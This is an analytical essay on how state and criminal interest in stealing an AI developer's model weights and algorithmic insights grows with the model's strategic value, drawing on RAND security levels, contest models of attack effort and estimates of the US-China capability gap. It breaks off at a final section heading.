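# How attacker interest in an AI developer grows with its models' perceived strategic value

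## What is stolen from AI developers, by whom, and how protection is graded

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains large artificial intelligence models. Its valuable secrets attract thieves, and its success changes who those thieves are and how hard they try. A small laboratory with an unremarkable model has to worry mainly about opportunistic hackers and the occasional dishonest employee. If the same laboratory then trains a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, a foreign government may decide that the model would help its army or economy and send an intelligence service to steal it. The laboratory's defenses could then fail even if they are as good as they were a year earlier, because they face a stronger attacker.

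### What a thief may want

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that the training process adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, focuses on them because they embody the computing power, data and developer's methods that went into training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. Running the finished model costs far less. RAND estimated under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and at that rate GPT-4's training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens.

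A copy of the weights works as well as the original. To run the model, a thief needs enough computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which RAND thought a thief might be able to infer from the weights. Few industrial secrets are so easy to use; someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine, for example, still has to master the alloys and build the factory. The developer also loses control over how people use the model, because many safeguards are built into the weights or into layers closely tied to them, and anyone who has the file can remove them.

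The size of a frontier model's weights makes them somewhat easier to protect. They fill terabytes of storage, so a developer has a fair chance of noticing an unauthorized transfer, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file.

Algorithmic insights are much harder to protect. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines them as new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems materially better or cheaper. They include discoveries about architecture and training, methods that developers apply after the main training run, and ways to get faster or better answers from a finished model. Some insights run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop warned that a chat at a party could give away an idea as important as the attention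 mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who is short of chips therefore has a particular reason to want better algorithms.

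Distillation copies some of a model's abilities by training a weaker model on its outputs, which doesn't require breaking into anything. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. A rival can do it to someone else's model by posing as a customer and collecting answers in bulk. This gives the rival a partial imitation of the model, but not its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of gathering over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

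Training data are probably less worth stealing, since developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from suppliers that a rival can also approach. Plans may be worth more, because a competitor who learns which research directions a developer has abandoned can skip them too.

Employees are also targets, because they know the insights and hold credentials for many of the other assets. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence, the recruiting or pressuring of people, as their top concern about insights. The methods on RAND's list include bribery, extortion, seduction and planting a spy among job applicants. Information can also leak without a spy when an employee talks too freely at a conference.

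### Who the thieves are

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that potential thieves of model weights range from amateur hackers to states. Criminal groups mostly want money, from extortion or resale. Competitors want to skip research they would otherwise have to do. Employees may have a grievance or someone willing to buy the weights, and they start with access that an outsider would need months to gain.

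State services have more patience and resources than any of these. They can intercept communications and give their officers legal protection. They also reuse tools from earlier operations, so another break-in may cost them little. RAND therefore warns against judging a system safe based on what an attack would cost from scratch.

Whether a developer plans to stop a state's attacks depends on how much effort the state makes. The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a list of the attackers that Anthropic meant to stop under one of its security standards. The list included politically motivated hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programs that use familiar techniques against many targets. It did not include state operations that target the company specifically and use novel methods. Anthropic expected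 to need a higher standard against those later, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically.

### How a government turns a wish into an operation

Before an intelligence service targets a particular company, someone in government has to want something the company has. An office then has to rank that request against others and find money for it. The resulting instructions, which tell the services what to collect, are called tasking.

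The US Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) documents the Soviet version unusually well. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, designers in twelve industries sent requests for Western documents and equipment to the Military Industrial Commission, or VPK, which oversaw all Soviet weapons development. The VPK turned the requests into a list of requirements. An entry could name the ministries that had asked, the service responsible, the Western firm that had the item, and sometimes individuals. It could also give a priority code and a spending limit. One entry from the 1970s was for memory components for a cruise missile's computer. Three ministries wanted them, the code was A-I ("most critical"), and the limit was 170,000 rubles.

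The VPK had about half a billion rubles a year to pay for all this, roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. It divided the requirements among the KGB, the military intelligence service GRU, at least four other Soviet agencies and the services of East European allies. The ministries then evaluated what they received, and every year the VPK reported to the Soviet leadership how many requirements the collectors had satisfied. In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements a year. The collectors satisfied about a third of them, and the rest stayed on the list.

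The Pentagon published this account to persuade Western companies and governments to guard their technology better, so it had a reason to make the program look formidable. Its description of the procedure is less open to doubt than its claims about scale, because the National Academies also describe the VPK and the intelligence services as jointly directing the choice of requirements, but call the effort only "reportedly" massive.

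China collects some of its requests for foreign technology more openly. Its Ministry of Science and Technology asks Chinese firms and institutes to state on forms which technical achievements would speed their growth, and passes the answers to more than 140 science diplomats abroad. *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) examines 642 projects that these diplomats recommended between 2015 and 2020, half of which concerned biotechnology or AI. The diplomats mostly suggest investments, licenses and joint ventures, which are legal, and the study treats the list as a sign of intent, so it is not evidence of orders to hackers. The list does show that private firms have a working channel for taking technical problems to the state, through which a commercial competitor can get a government's help.

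In the United States, the ranking is a table. Under *ICD 204* (2007), a directive that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has since revised, the president approves a set of intelligence topics, and officials assign priorities to the countries and groups that matter for each. Agencies use the table to allocate their collectors and analysts. President Biden later wrote in a memorandum, reported by ExecutiveGov, that the president's priorities should also inform intelligence budgets and personnel.

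AI's rise in this ranking has been public. A White House memorandum of October 2024 made rivals' operations against the American AI sector a top intelligence priority, as Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) reported. That order was defensive, but its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collection on foreign AI technologies, from chips to models to applications, that threaten American security or competitiveness. Foreign developers can therefore learn from the memorandum that they may be targets. Governments seldom publish such orders, so American developers usually have to guess where they rank on a foreign government's list.

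### RAND's two scales

RAND sorted attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and prior access behind them. OC1 covers attacks by one person with a few days and up to $1,000, and OC5 covers state operations that may cost up to $1 billion. Each grade has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5.

| Grade | Operational capacity (the attack) | Security level (the defense) |
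|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1: amateur attempts | SL1: can likely stop amateur attempts |
| 2 | OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | SL2: can likely stop most professional opportunistic efforts |
| 3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | SL3: can likely stop crime syndicates or insiders |
| 4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | SL4: can likely stop most standard operations by such institutions |
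| 5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations |

An OC grade applies to a single operation, so the same attacker can receive more than one grade. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it works on a low-priority target and as OC3 when it commits fully. The difference between OC4 and OC5 also depends largely on how much a state cares about the result.

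RAND defines each security level by the attacker that a system must withstand. It also lists measures for each level, and the lists grow quickly, from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. These lists are estimates of what it would take to stop the attacker in question, drawn from interviews with about thirty experts. A developer could therefore install everything on the SL4 list and still not have SL4 if a standard state operation would get through. A system can also drop to a lower level because attackers have improved, even if its owner changes nothing.

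The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's wording is also more cautious at the top, where a system need only "plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks. SL1 to SL3 are therefore fairly firm standards, but SL4 and SL5 are better read as informed guesses, which is a problem because those are the levels that matter against states.

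The second RAND study keeps the five attack grades and adds a separate set of levels for algorithmic insights. A developer may sensibly aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

### From value to required protection

If a developer's success raises the threat against it, it does so in several steps. The developer first trains a model that would be valuable to a foreign state. Officials there then have to notice the model and estimate what they would gain by obtaining it. This estimate is the model's perceived strategic value, and it may be far too high or far too low. The officials must also give the model priority over the other things the state wants to know about, such as missiles, neighbors and domestic enemies. That priority should bring officers, hackers, money and time. The state's intelligence service uses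 these to mount an attack of a higher grade than the developer has faced before, perhaps OC4 where the worst had been OC3, and the developer needs protection to match.

One step does not always lead to the next. A government that badly wants a technology may buy it rather than steal it, as Chinese firms apparently did in many of the cases that Fedasiuk and colleagues followed up. Of the 30 companies they sampled from the diplomats' list, 14 had parted with their technology through licenses, joint ventures, sales or takeovers. An intelligence service may also receive orders and funding but obtain nothing, as happened with most Soviet requirements in any one year. The developer sees little of this process except the attacks it detects, which come near the end.

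## Attacker priority and attacker capability

An intelligence service that could break into almost any company still has few highly skilled people and a long list of requests, so it runs modest operations against most targets and makes its best effort against only a handful. The danger to a particular AI developer depends on attacker capability (what the service could do if it committed everything it has) and attacker priority (how much of that capability it commits to that developer).

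A state builds capability over decades by training people, developing tools and recruiting sources, but it can change its priorities with one decision. When a developer trains an impressive model, foreign spies may have a reason to put more of their skill into attacking that developer, even though the model does not make them any more skilled.

### The same service at OC4 and OC5

According to RAND's full definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, the most capable states can run standard (OC4) operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. A developer that goes from being an OC4 target to an OC5 target may therefore face attackers from the same organization as before.

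| Grade | People | Time | Budget, up to | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access |
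| OC3 (insider) | An employee with less expertise | Not specified | Much less than the above | Significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The same kinds of state resources, plus infrastructure and access built over decades |

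These figures are rough upper limits, and RAND describes the grades as thresholds on a continuum. From OC2 upward, the number of people grows tenfold at each step. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. An OC5 operation also lasts longer than an OC4 operation. If it runs for three years, its staff put in 3,000 person-years of work, compared with 100 for OC4.

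A state that ran 100 OC4 operations in a year, each at the upper limit and with its own staff, would need 10,000 people and $1 billion. One OC5 operation would need 1,000 people and, if its budget were spread over four years, $250 million a year. On these numbers, a leading state could pay for an OC5 operation by giving up about 25 OC4 operations a year for four years, which it would do only for something it wanted very much.

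A poorer state has fewer options. RAND cites a US defense budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and reports that put North Korea's spending at $400 million to $800 million. The same OC5 operation, at $250 million a year, would take about 7% of the American budget but roughly a third to two-thirds of the North Korean one. North Korea might want a model as much as a richer state does and still be unable to mount the same attack.

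### Why one more operation is cheap for a state

The cost of an attack from scratch is a misleading guide to how safe a developer's secrets are. RAND gives the example of an estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code on other people's computers through the Chrome browser. A developer might wrongly conclude from this that its secrets are safe from anyone who values them at less than $500,000.

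The estimate may be right for a criminal who starts with nothing, but a state may have paid the $500,000 years ago. If it has already used the tool on twenty targets, the average cost per target is $25,000, but trying a twenty-first costs only the labor. This marginal cost is what matters when the state decides whether to attack another target.

States have good reason to build up such a stock, because some flaws are in software that nearly everyone uses rather than in one company's system. For instance, RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws reported over nine years in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Capable attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them, so RAND expects these attackers to hold several unreported ones at any time.

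Each time a service uses a tool, it risks exposing it. If the target notices something odd and the software's maker repairs the flaw, the service loses the tool everywhere. Suppose a tool is still worth $5 million to the service and one more use carries a 10% risk of exposure. That adds an expected $500,000 to the cost of the operation, even if the labor costs almost nothing. A service might accept that risk only for an important target. Higher priority can therefore bring better tools as well as more people, so a developer that has seen only ordinary tools has learned little about what the same attacker keeps in reserve.

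### Repeated attempts

A state can also respond to a more attractive target by attacking it more often. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1-(1-p)^n. When p is 5%, that chance is 40% for ten attempts, 64% for twenty and 92% for fifty.

The more often an attacker tries, the larger the share of attempts a defender must stop to keep the same level of risk. Stopping 90% of attempts keeps the risk at 10% if the attacker tries once. If the attacker tries twenty times, the defender has to stop about 99.5% of them. SL4 requires only that a system can likely stop most standard state operations. A developer could meet SL4 and still lose its weights if a state became more interested and launched ten such operations, even if the developer never faced an OC5 operation.

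The formula overestimates the risk when attempts share a weakness. Suppose they all rely on one flaw, and there is a 5% chance that the developer's system has it. Twenty attempts then have the same 5% chance of success as one. Uncertainty about the defenses also makes the formula overestimate the risk, but by less. If the defenses are equally likely to be perfect or to let through 10% of attempts, each attempt still has a 5% chance on average, but the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 44%, compared with 64% if the attempts were independent.

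A failed attempt may make the next one more likely to succeed by showing the attacker how the network is laid out, or less likely by alerting the defender, who then closes the gap. Attempts are probably closest to independent when they use different routes, such as a software flaw, a bribed employee and a tampered part from a supplier. RAND lists 38 methods of stealing weights, grouped into nine categories, and warns that methods of different kinds can often serve as independent paths. A team of 1,000 can pursue many of these methods at once.

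Attacks also cluster in time. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) uses a Hawkes process, in which each attack temporarily raises the rate at which further attacks arrive. In the paper's illustrative example, this effect raises the long-run average from a base rate of 27 attacks per period to 67.5. The paper cites studies in which data breaches fit this pattern better than one where attacks arrive independently. Those studies cover breaches in general, so they are weak evidence about spies, but they do suggest that a quiet year is a poor guide to how many attempts a developer may face at once.

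### A simple contest model

Economists have a standard formula, named after Gordon Tullock, for contests in which each side's chance of winning depends on how much it spends. It was first used to study rent-seeking, the use of resources to win favors or privileges. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes it as well suited to cybersecurity investment because extra spending helps, but by less and less. The numbers in the version below are illustrative and are not estimates for any real developer.

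Let a be the attacker's effort and d the developer's defense effort, both in the same unit, say millions of dollars. The attack succeeds with probability a/(a+d), so equal efforts give an even chance. If the stolen model is worth V to the attacker, the attacker chooses a to maximize

V·a/(a+d) - a.

Another unit of effort is worthwhile as long as it adds more than one unit to the expected gain. If V is greater than d, this holds until V·d/(a+d)² = 1, so the best effort is a = √(dV) - d and the chance of success is 1 - √(d/V). If V is no greater than d, the attacker does best not to attack.

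| Value to attacker (V) | Defense (d) | Attacker's best effort (a) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 160 | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 810 | 90 | 10% |

The developer's defenses and the attacker's skills are the same in the second and fourth rows. Only the model's value differs, and the chance of theft rises from 50% to 90%. To hold the chance at 50%, the developer needs d = V/4, so a model worth 25 times as much needs 25 times the defense. Defense must also grow in proportion to value for any other target, but a stricter target requires more of it, such as d = 0.81V to hold the chance at 10%.

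The last three rows show that better defenses can increase an attacker's effort before they reduce it. As d rises from 10, the attacker spends more to overcome it until d = V/4, then spends less, and gives up at d = V. A developer that improves its security from a low level may therefore see heavier attacks even as its chance of losing the model falls.

Capability enters the model as a limit on a. Suppose a state can commit at most 50 units. When V is 40, the limit makes no difference because the state wants to commit only 10, as would a state with a hundred times the resources. When V is 1,000, the state wants to commit 90 but is limited to 50, which gives it an 83% chance of success. More capability therefore matters most against targets that a state already wants badly. Past investment also matters because it reduces the resources needed for each unit of effort. Halving those resources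 has the same effect on the attacker's choice as doubling V.

Ebel and Mitra (2022) find a similar pattern with a different model in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*. Their attacker chooses how many independent attempts to make, each at a fixed cost. By their formulas, if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who would gain ten times the cost of an attempt does not attack at all. At 100 times the cost, the attacker makes about 32 attempts and has an 81% chance of success, and at 1,000 times, about 77 attempts and a 98% chance. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to deter the attacker the "Price of Deterrence". To deter the attacker who would gain 1,000 times the cost, the developer would have to reduce the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 0.1%.

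Both models leave out a lot. The Tullock formula depends only on the ratio of attack to defense effort, so doubling both leaves the attacker's chance of success unchanged, which may not be true of real networks. It also assumes a particular return on effort. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses a more general version that raises each effort to a power. With 90 units of attack against 10 of defense, a power of 2 raises the attacker's chance from 90% to 99%, and a power of one-half lowers it to 75%. Nobody has measured which power fits espionage against AI developers.

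The contest model also has one attacker, who knows V and d and cares only about the average result. In reality, several states may attack the same developer, and each may misjudge the value of its AI model. Some costs, such as setting up a front company, come before the first attempt and do not grow with effort. The contest model also leaves out time, although a state can raise its effort faster than a developer can rebuild its data centers. The contest model supports the direction of the effect and the claim that defense may have to grow roughly in step with value, but it does not support any particular budget.

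### How this differs from standard risk assessment

Security planners already distinguish between capability and priority. Organizations that follow the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a standard reference from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rate each potential adversary by capability, intent and targeting. Many analysts use a similar trio of capability, intent and opportunity, where opportunity means the openings a target leaves. Intent and targeting together are close to what priority means here, and opportunity corresponds to a low d.

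NIST also separates the likelihood that an adversary will start an attack from the likelihood that the attack will succeed. This is sensible, but it encourages an organization to rate each factor separately and keep the ratings until the next review. In the contest model, the factors depend on each other. Attackers put in more effort when the AI model is more valuable, and some improvements in defense also increase their effort. NIST prescribes no formula for combining the ratings, so an organization could account for this dependence, but it would have to do so on its own initiative.

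The best-known economic model of security spending has a similar gap. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published it in 2002, and Callegaro and colleagues explain it clearly. The defender faces an attack with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability v, and a successful attack costs the defender ℓ, so the expected loss is p·v·ℓ. Extra security lowers v, with diminishing returns, and the defender spends until another dollar saves less than a dollar of expected loss. For a broad class of cases, optimal spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

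Suppose a developer would lose $1 billion from a theft, puts the probability of an attack at 50%, and thinks an attack would succeed 40% of the time. Its expected loss is $200 million, and its spending limit under the Gordon-Loeb model is about $74 million. If a new AI model makes an attack certain, the limit doubles, but only if the developer updates the attack probability, because the Gordon-Loeb model doesn't connect that probability to the value of what the developer holds.

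Ebel and Mitra found that defense spending based on the Gordon-Loeb model is generally too low when the attacker can respond, and that the defender may reasonably spend nearly as much as the potential loss. They also found cases in which the best choice jumps from full deterrence to no extra spending, because partial deterrence would be costly and still leave the attacker with good reason to try.

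A developer may underprotect a model that is worth more to a foreign state than its theft would cost the company. In the contest model, a developer that moves first and counts only its own loss L does best with d = L²/(4V), as long as V is at least half of L. If L is 200 and V is 1,000, the developer buys 10 units of defense and faces a 90% chance of theft. More protection would cost it more than it saved, and its best level of defense falls as V grows. If something like this is true in practice, companies pursuing their own interests will not supply enough security against states, and a government that cares about the theft would have to pay for some of the protection or require it.

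### Scarce experts and fear of exposure

The contest model puts no limit on how much effort an attacker can buy, but a state cannot hire 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge whenever a company announces a new model. RAND says that even the most advanced states rarely carry out OC5 operations, which need dedicated teams to research the particular target. RAND also cites congressional testimony in which the FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, but that figure doesn't show how many could work at this level, and the director was speaking to a subcommittee that decides on the bureau's funding.

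The scarcity of elite teams weakens the link between a developer's value and the effort attackers put into targeting it, at least for a year or two. Once those teams are busy, they can give a developer attention only by taking it from another target. The danger to a developer then depends on its rank among targets as well as its absolute value, and a war or crisis elsewhere might reduce that danger. Scarcity protects the highest-ranked developers least, because the few elite teams will target them first.

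AI may also make the shortage less severe. In a May 2025 talk (*Security*), Thiergart (2025) pointed out that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. A service that can leave more of this work to AI needs fewer experts for each operation.

Fear of exposure can also stop a state from attacking, because a state that gets caught may lose tools and agents and face sanctions or retaliation. Suppose these risks add a fixed expected loss E to any attack in the contest model. Before subtracting E, the attacker's net gain is (√V - √d)². If d is 10, this gain is 10 for a developer with a V of 40 and 810 for one with a V of 1,000. If E is 100, the state leaves the first developer alone and attacks the second with as much effort as it would if E were zero.

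Fear of exposure therefore protects developers, but mainly those that attackers find less interesting. It can also make attacks escalate more suddenly, since a developer may go from no serious attacks to very serious ones once its model is valuable enough that the gain from an attack exceeds the risk. It is hard to know how much attackers fear exposure in practice. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, which suggests that states often have little to fear from publicity.

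### Planning without knowing the attacker's intentions

NIST warns that assessments of advanced persistent threats, the patient and well-equipped attackers that usually work for states, can be quite uncertain. Some defenders therefore prefer to ignore intentions and prepare for whatever the strongest attacker could do. There is a good case for this, because attackers hide their intentions and can change them quickly, while strong defenses take years to build.

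If every developer followed the rule strictly, however, they would all have to prepare for OC5, whatever models they had. The measures are expensive and slow down research, and in 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about forty people working to make SL5 available to American laboratories, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. That was a personal impression and is now well over a year old, but it suggests that most were still far from SL5. A developer in that position has to decide which attackers to prepare for first, based on who is likely to attack.

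The framework by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues specifies what protection a developer would need against an attacker of a given grade, but leaves the developer to judge which grade it faces. Anthropic made such a judgment in May 2025, when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard already did not cover highly sophisticated employees working for a state. After the revision, it also did not cover any other sophisticated insiders or anyone whom a state had recruited or compromised. States had not become less able to recruit employees, so the company was choosing which threats the standard should cover.

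Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. It recommends that all frontier developers with such systems have security roughly at SL4, adjusted for the strongest plausible attackers that no credible safety regime restrains. Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation regardless of what its competitors do, but it plans research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. The word "plausible" makes the recommendation depend on attackers' intentions as well as their capabilities, since an attacker is plausible only if it might want to attack. There is also some tension in the recommendation, because SL4 is meant to withstand a state's standard operations, while AI that can do the work of a leading research team seems an obvious target for a top-priority operation.

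### Whether any defense can stop a top-priority operation

Some security practitioners think this planning is futile at SL5, the highest grade, because nobody can protect a file in daily use against a leading state that has made stealing it a top priority. A model that serves customers runs on many machines, which have to communicate with the outside world. Engineers maintain those machines and suppliers make their parts, and a patient attacker needs only one person or component to fail. The practitioners also doubt that companies would ever accept the isolation and supplier restrictions that SL5 requires. They expect companies to adopt weaker measures and call them equivalent.

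RAND's own findings give this view some support. In 2024, RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and ordinary industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its SL5 measures keep the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production, and it called for more research on how to run a model for customers at that level. Thiergart listed as an open question whether developers could keep serving their models at SL5.

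How much this matters depends on how long the file has to stay secret. A defense with a 10% chance of failing each year has an 81% chance of lasting two years but only a 59% chance of lasting five. Two years may be enough for a model that newer ones will soon surpass. It is unclear whether anyone can keep the file secret for even that long against an OC5 operation. There is no good record of past cases, because states hide their successes and a developer that defeats such an operation may never learn how serious it was.

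The pessimists are probably right about developers that serve their models over the internet with the security they have today. Strong defenses would still help those developers, because they can stop states that lack the resources for OC5 and force states that have them to give up more of their other operations. But if a leading state has already made a developer its top target, the developer should plan for possibly losing the weights anyway.

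## What stolen model weights are worth to a rival

The contest model treated V, the value of a stolen AI model to the attacker, as known. One way to estimate V is to add up what the thief saves. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a policy research center at Georgetown University, listed three such savings in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026): a world-class team, months of research and the cost of training.

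How much better the stolen model is than the rival's own, and for how long, is a more useful measure of the theft's value than the savings on training. A rival that will have an equally good model of its own in two months gains only those two months, however much the stolen model cost to train. The training cost also doesn't show what the theft is worth to a rival that couldn't build such a model at any price.

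### The advantage from a single theft

Suppose the stolen model scores D points above the rival's best model on some scale of capability. Suppose also that the rival's own models improve by c points a month without any theft, which is its catch-up speed. After t months, the stolen model is still better by D - ct points. The advantage disappears after D/c months, when the rival would have had an equally good model anyway. On a graph, the advantage forms a triangle with height D and length D/c, so the total is

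½ · D · D/c = D²/(2c).

The unit is the point-month, which is one extra point of capability for one month. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real model.

| Gap (D) | Duration if c = 1 | Total if c = 1 | Duration if c = 2 | Total if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3 months | 4.5 | 1.5 months | 2.25 |
| 6 points | 6 months | 18 | 3 months | 9 |
| 12 points | 12 months | 72 | 6 months | 36 |

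Doubling the gap between the stolen model and the rival's own quadruples the total value of the theft, because the stolen model starts twice as far ahead and stays ahead for twice as long. Doubling the speed at which the rival catches up halves the total.

Three quarters of the benefit comes in the first half of the period, so a developer that cannot stop a theft can still gain a lot by delaying it. If D is 6 and c is 1, a three-month delay cuts the total benefit from 18 to 4.5, as long as the thief doesn't take a newer model instead.

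If the leader improves by g points a month and is L months ahead, the gap in points is D = gL. When both sides improve at the same speed, the total is gL²/2. A six-month lead then gives 18 point-months if both sides gain one point a month, and 36 if both gain two. Faster progress makes a theft more valuable for the same lead in months, because each month of lead is worth more points.

### How far behind the rivals are

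Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It measured China's lag on each day by finding the last time the best American model had scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, counting differences of up to one point as ties. The lag peaked at 14 months, before a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024.

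In 2026, Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Open models lagged by four months under a lenient test, which counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled results. The lag was six months when Epoch required a higher score outright.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, runs its own tests. Some are private, so developers cannot have trained on the questions. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI had earlier tested DeepSeek's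 V4 on nine benchmarks, two of them private. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026), from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), also compares US and Chinese ECI scores.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
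| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, 8 ECI points |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber tasks |
| SCSP | Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | About 5 ECI points |

SCSP estimates that the gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 in November 2025. If c is 1, the total advantage from a theft would have been about 338 point-months on the first date, 4.5 on the second and 40.5 on the third.

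A catch-up speed of 1 is close to the recent record. SCSP puts the best Chinese model at about 139 points in January 2025 and Kimi K3, released 18 months later, at 158, a gain of just over one point a month. The American frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, or about 1.2 a month. Both figures are rough, partly because Epoch revises its scores as new results come in. The Chinese figure also includes any gains from distillation or undetected theft, so Chinese developers' unaided speed may be lower.

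Some measures show almost no gap between the top American and Chinese models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that it had closed "almost completely", and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the remaining difference at 2.7%. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In late November, however, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a Chinese lag of up to nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

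A gap of a few percent and a lag of six months can both be correct, because many tests are now so easy that the best models get similar scores. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of contest mathematics problems, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 97.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private test is probably the better guide to D. Epoch also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune the models more heavily to public tests.

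The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models appear in jumps, so a laggard's score usually falls between those of two older leading models. The estimated lag therefore also depends on whether the analyst uses the earlier model, the later one, or a smooth trend.

Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the gap for publicly available models. The gap may be larger for a thief, who could take an unreleased model, because developers do not always release their best ones. Squaring D also magnifies its error. Epoch's 8-point gap has a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points, which gives a range of 24.5 to 60.5 point-months when c is 1.

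Overall scores can also hide large differences in the abilities that interest intelligence services. Kimi K3 was only about 5 ECI points behind Claude Fable 5, but UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a wide gap in hacking. In 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack. The best models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5.

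### What the thief needs to run the model

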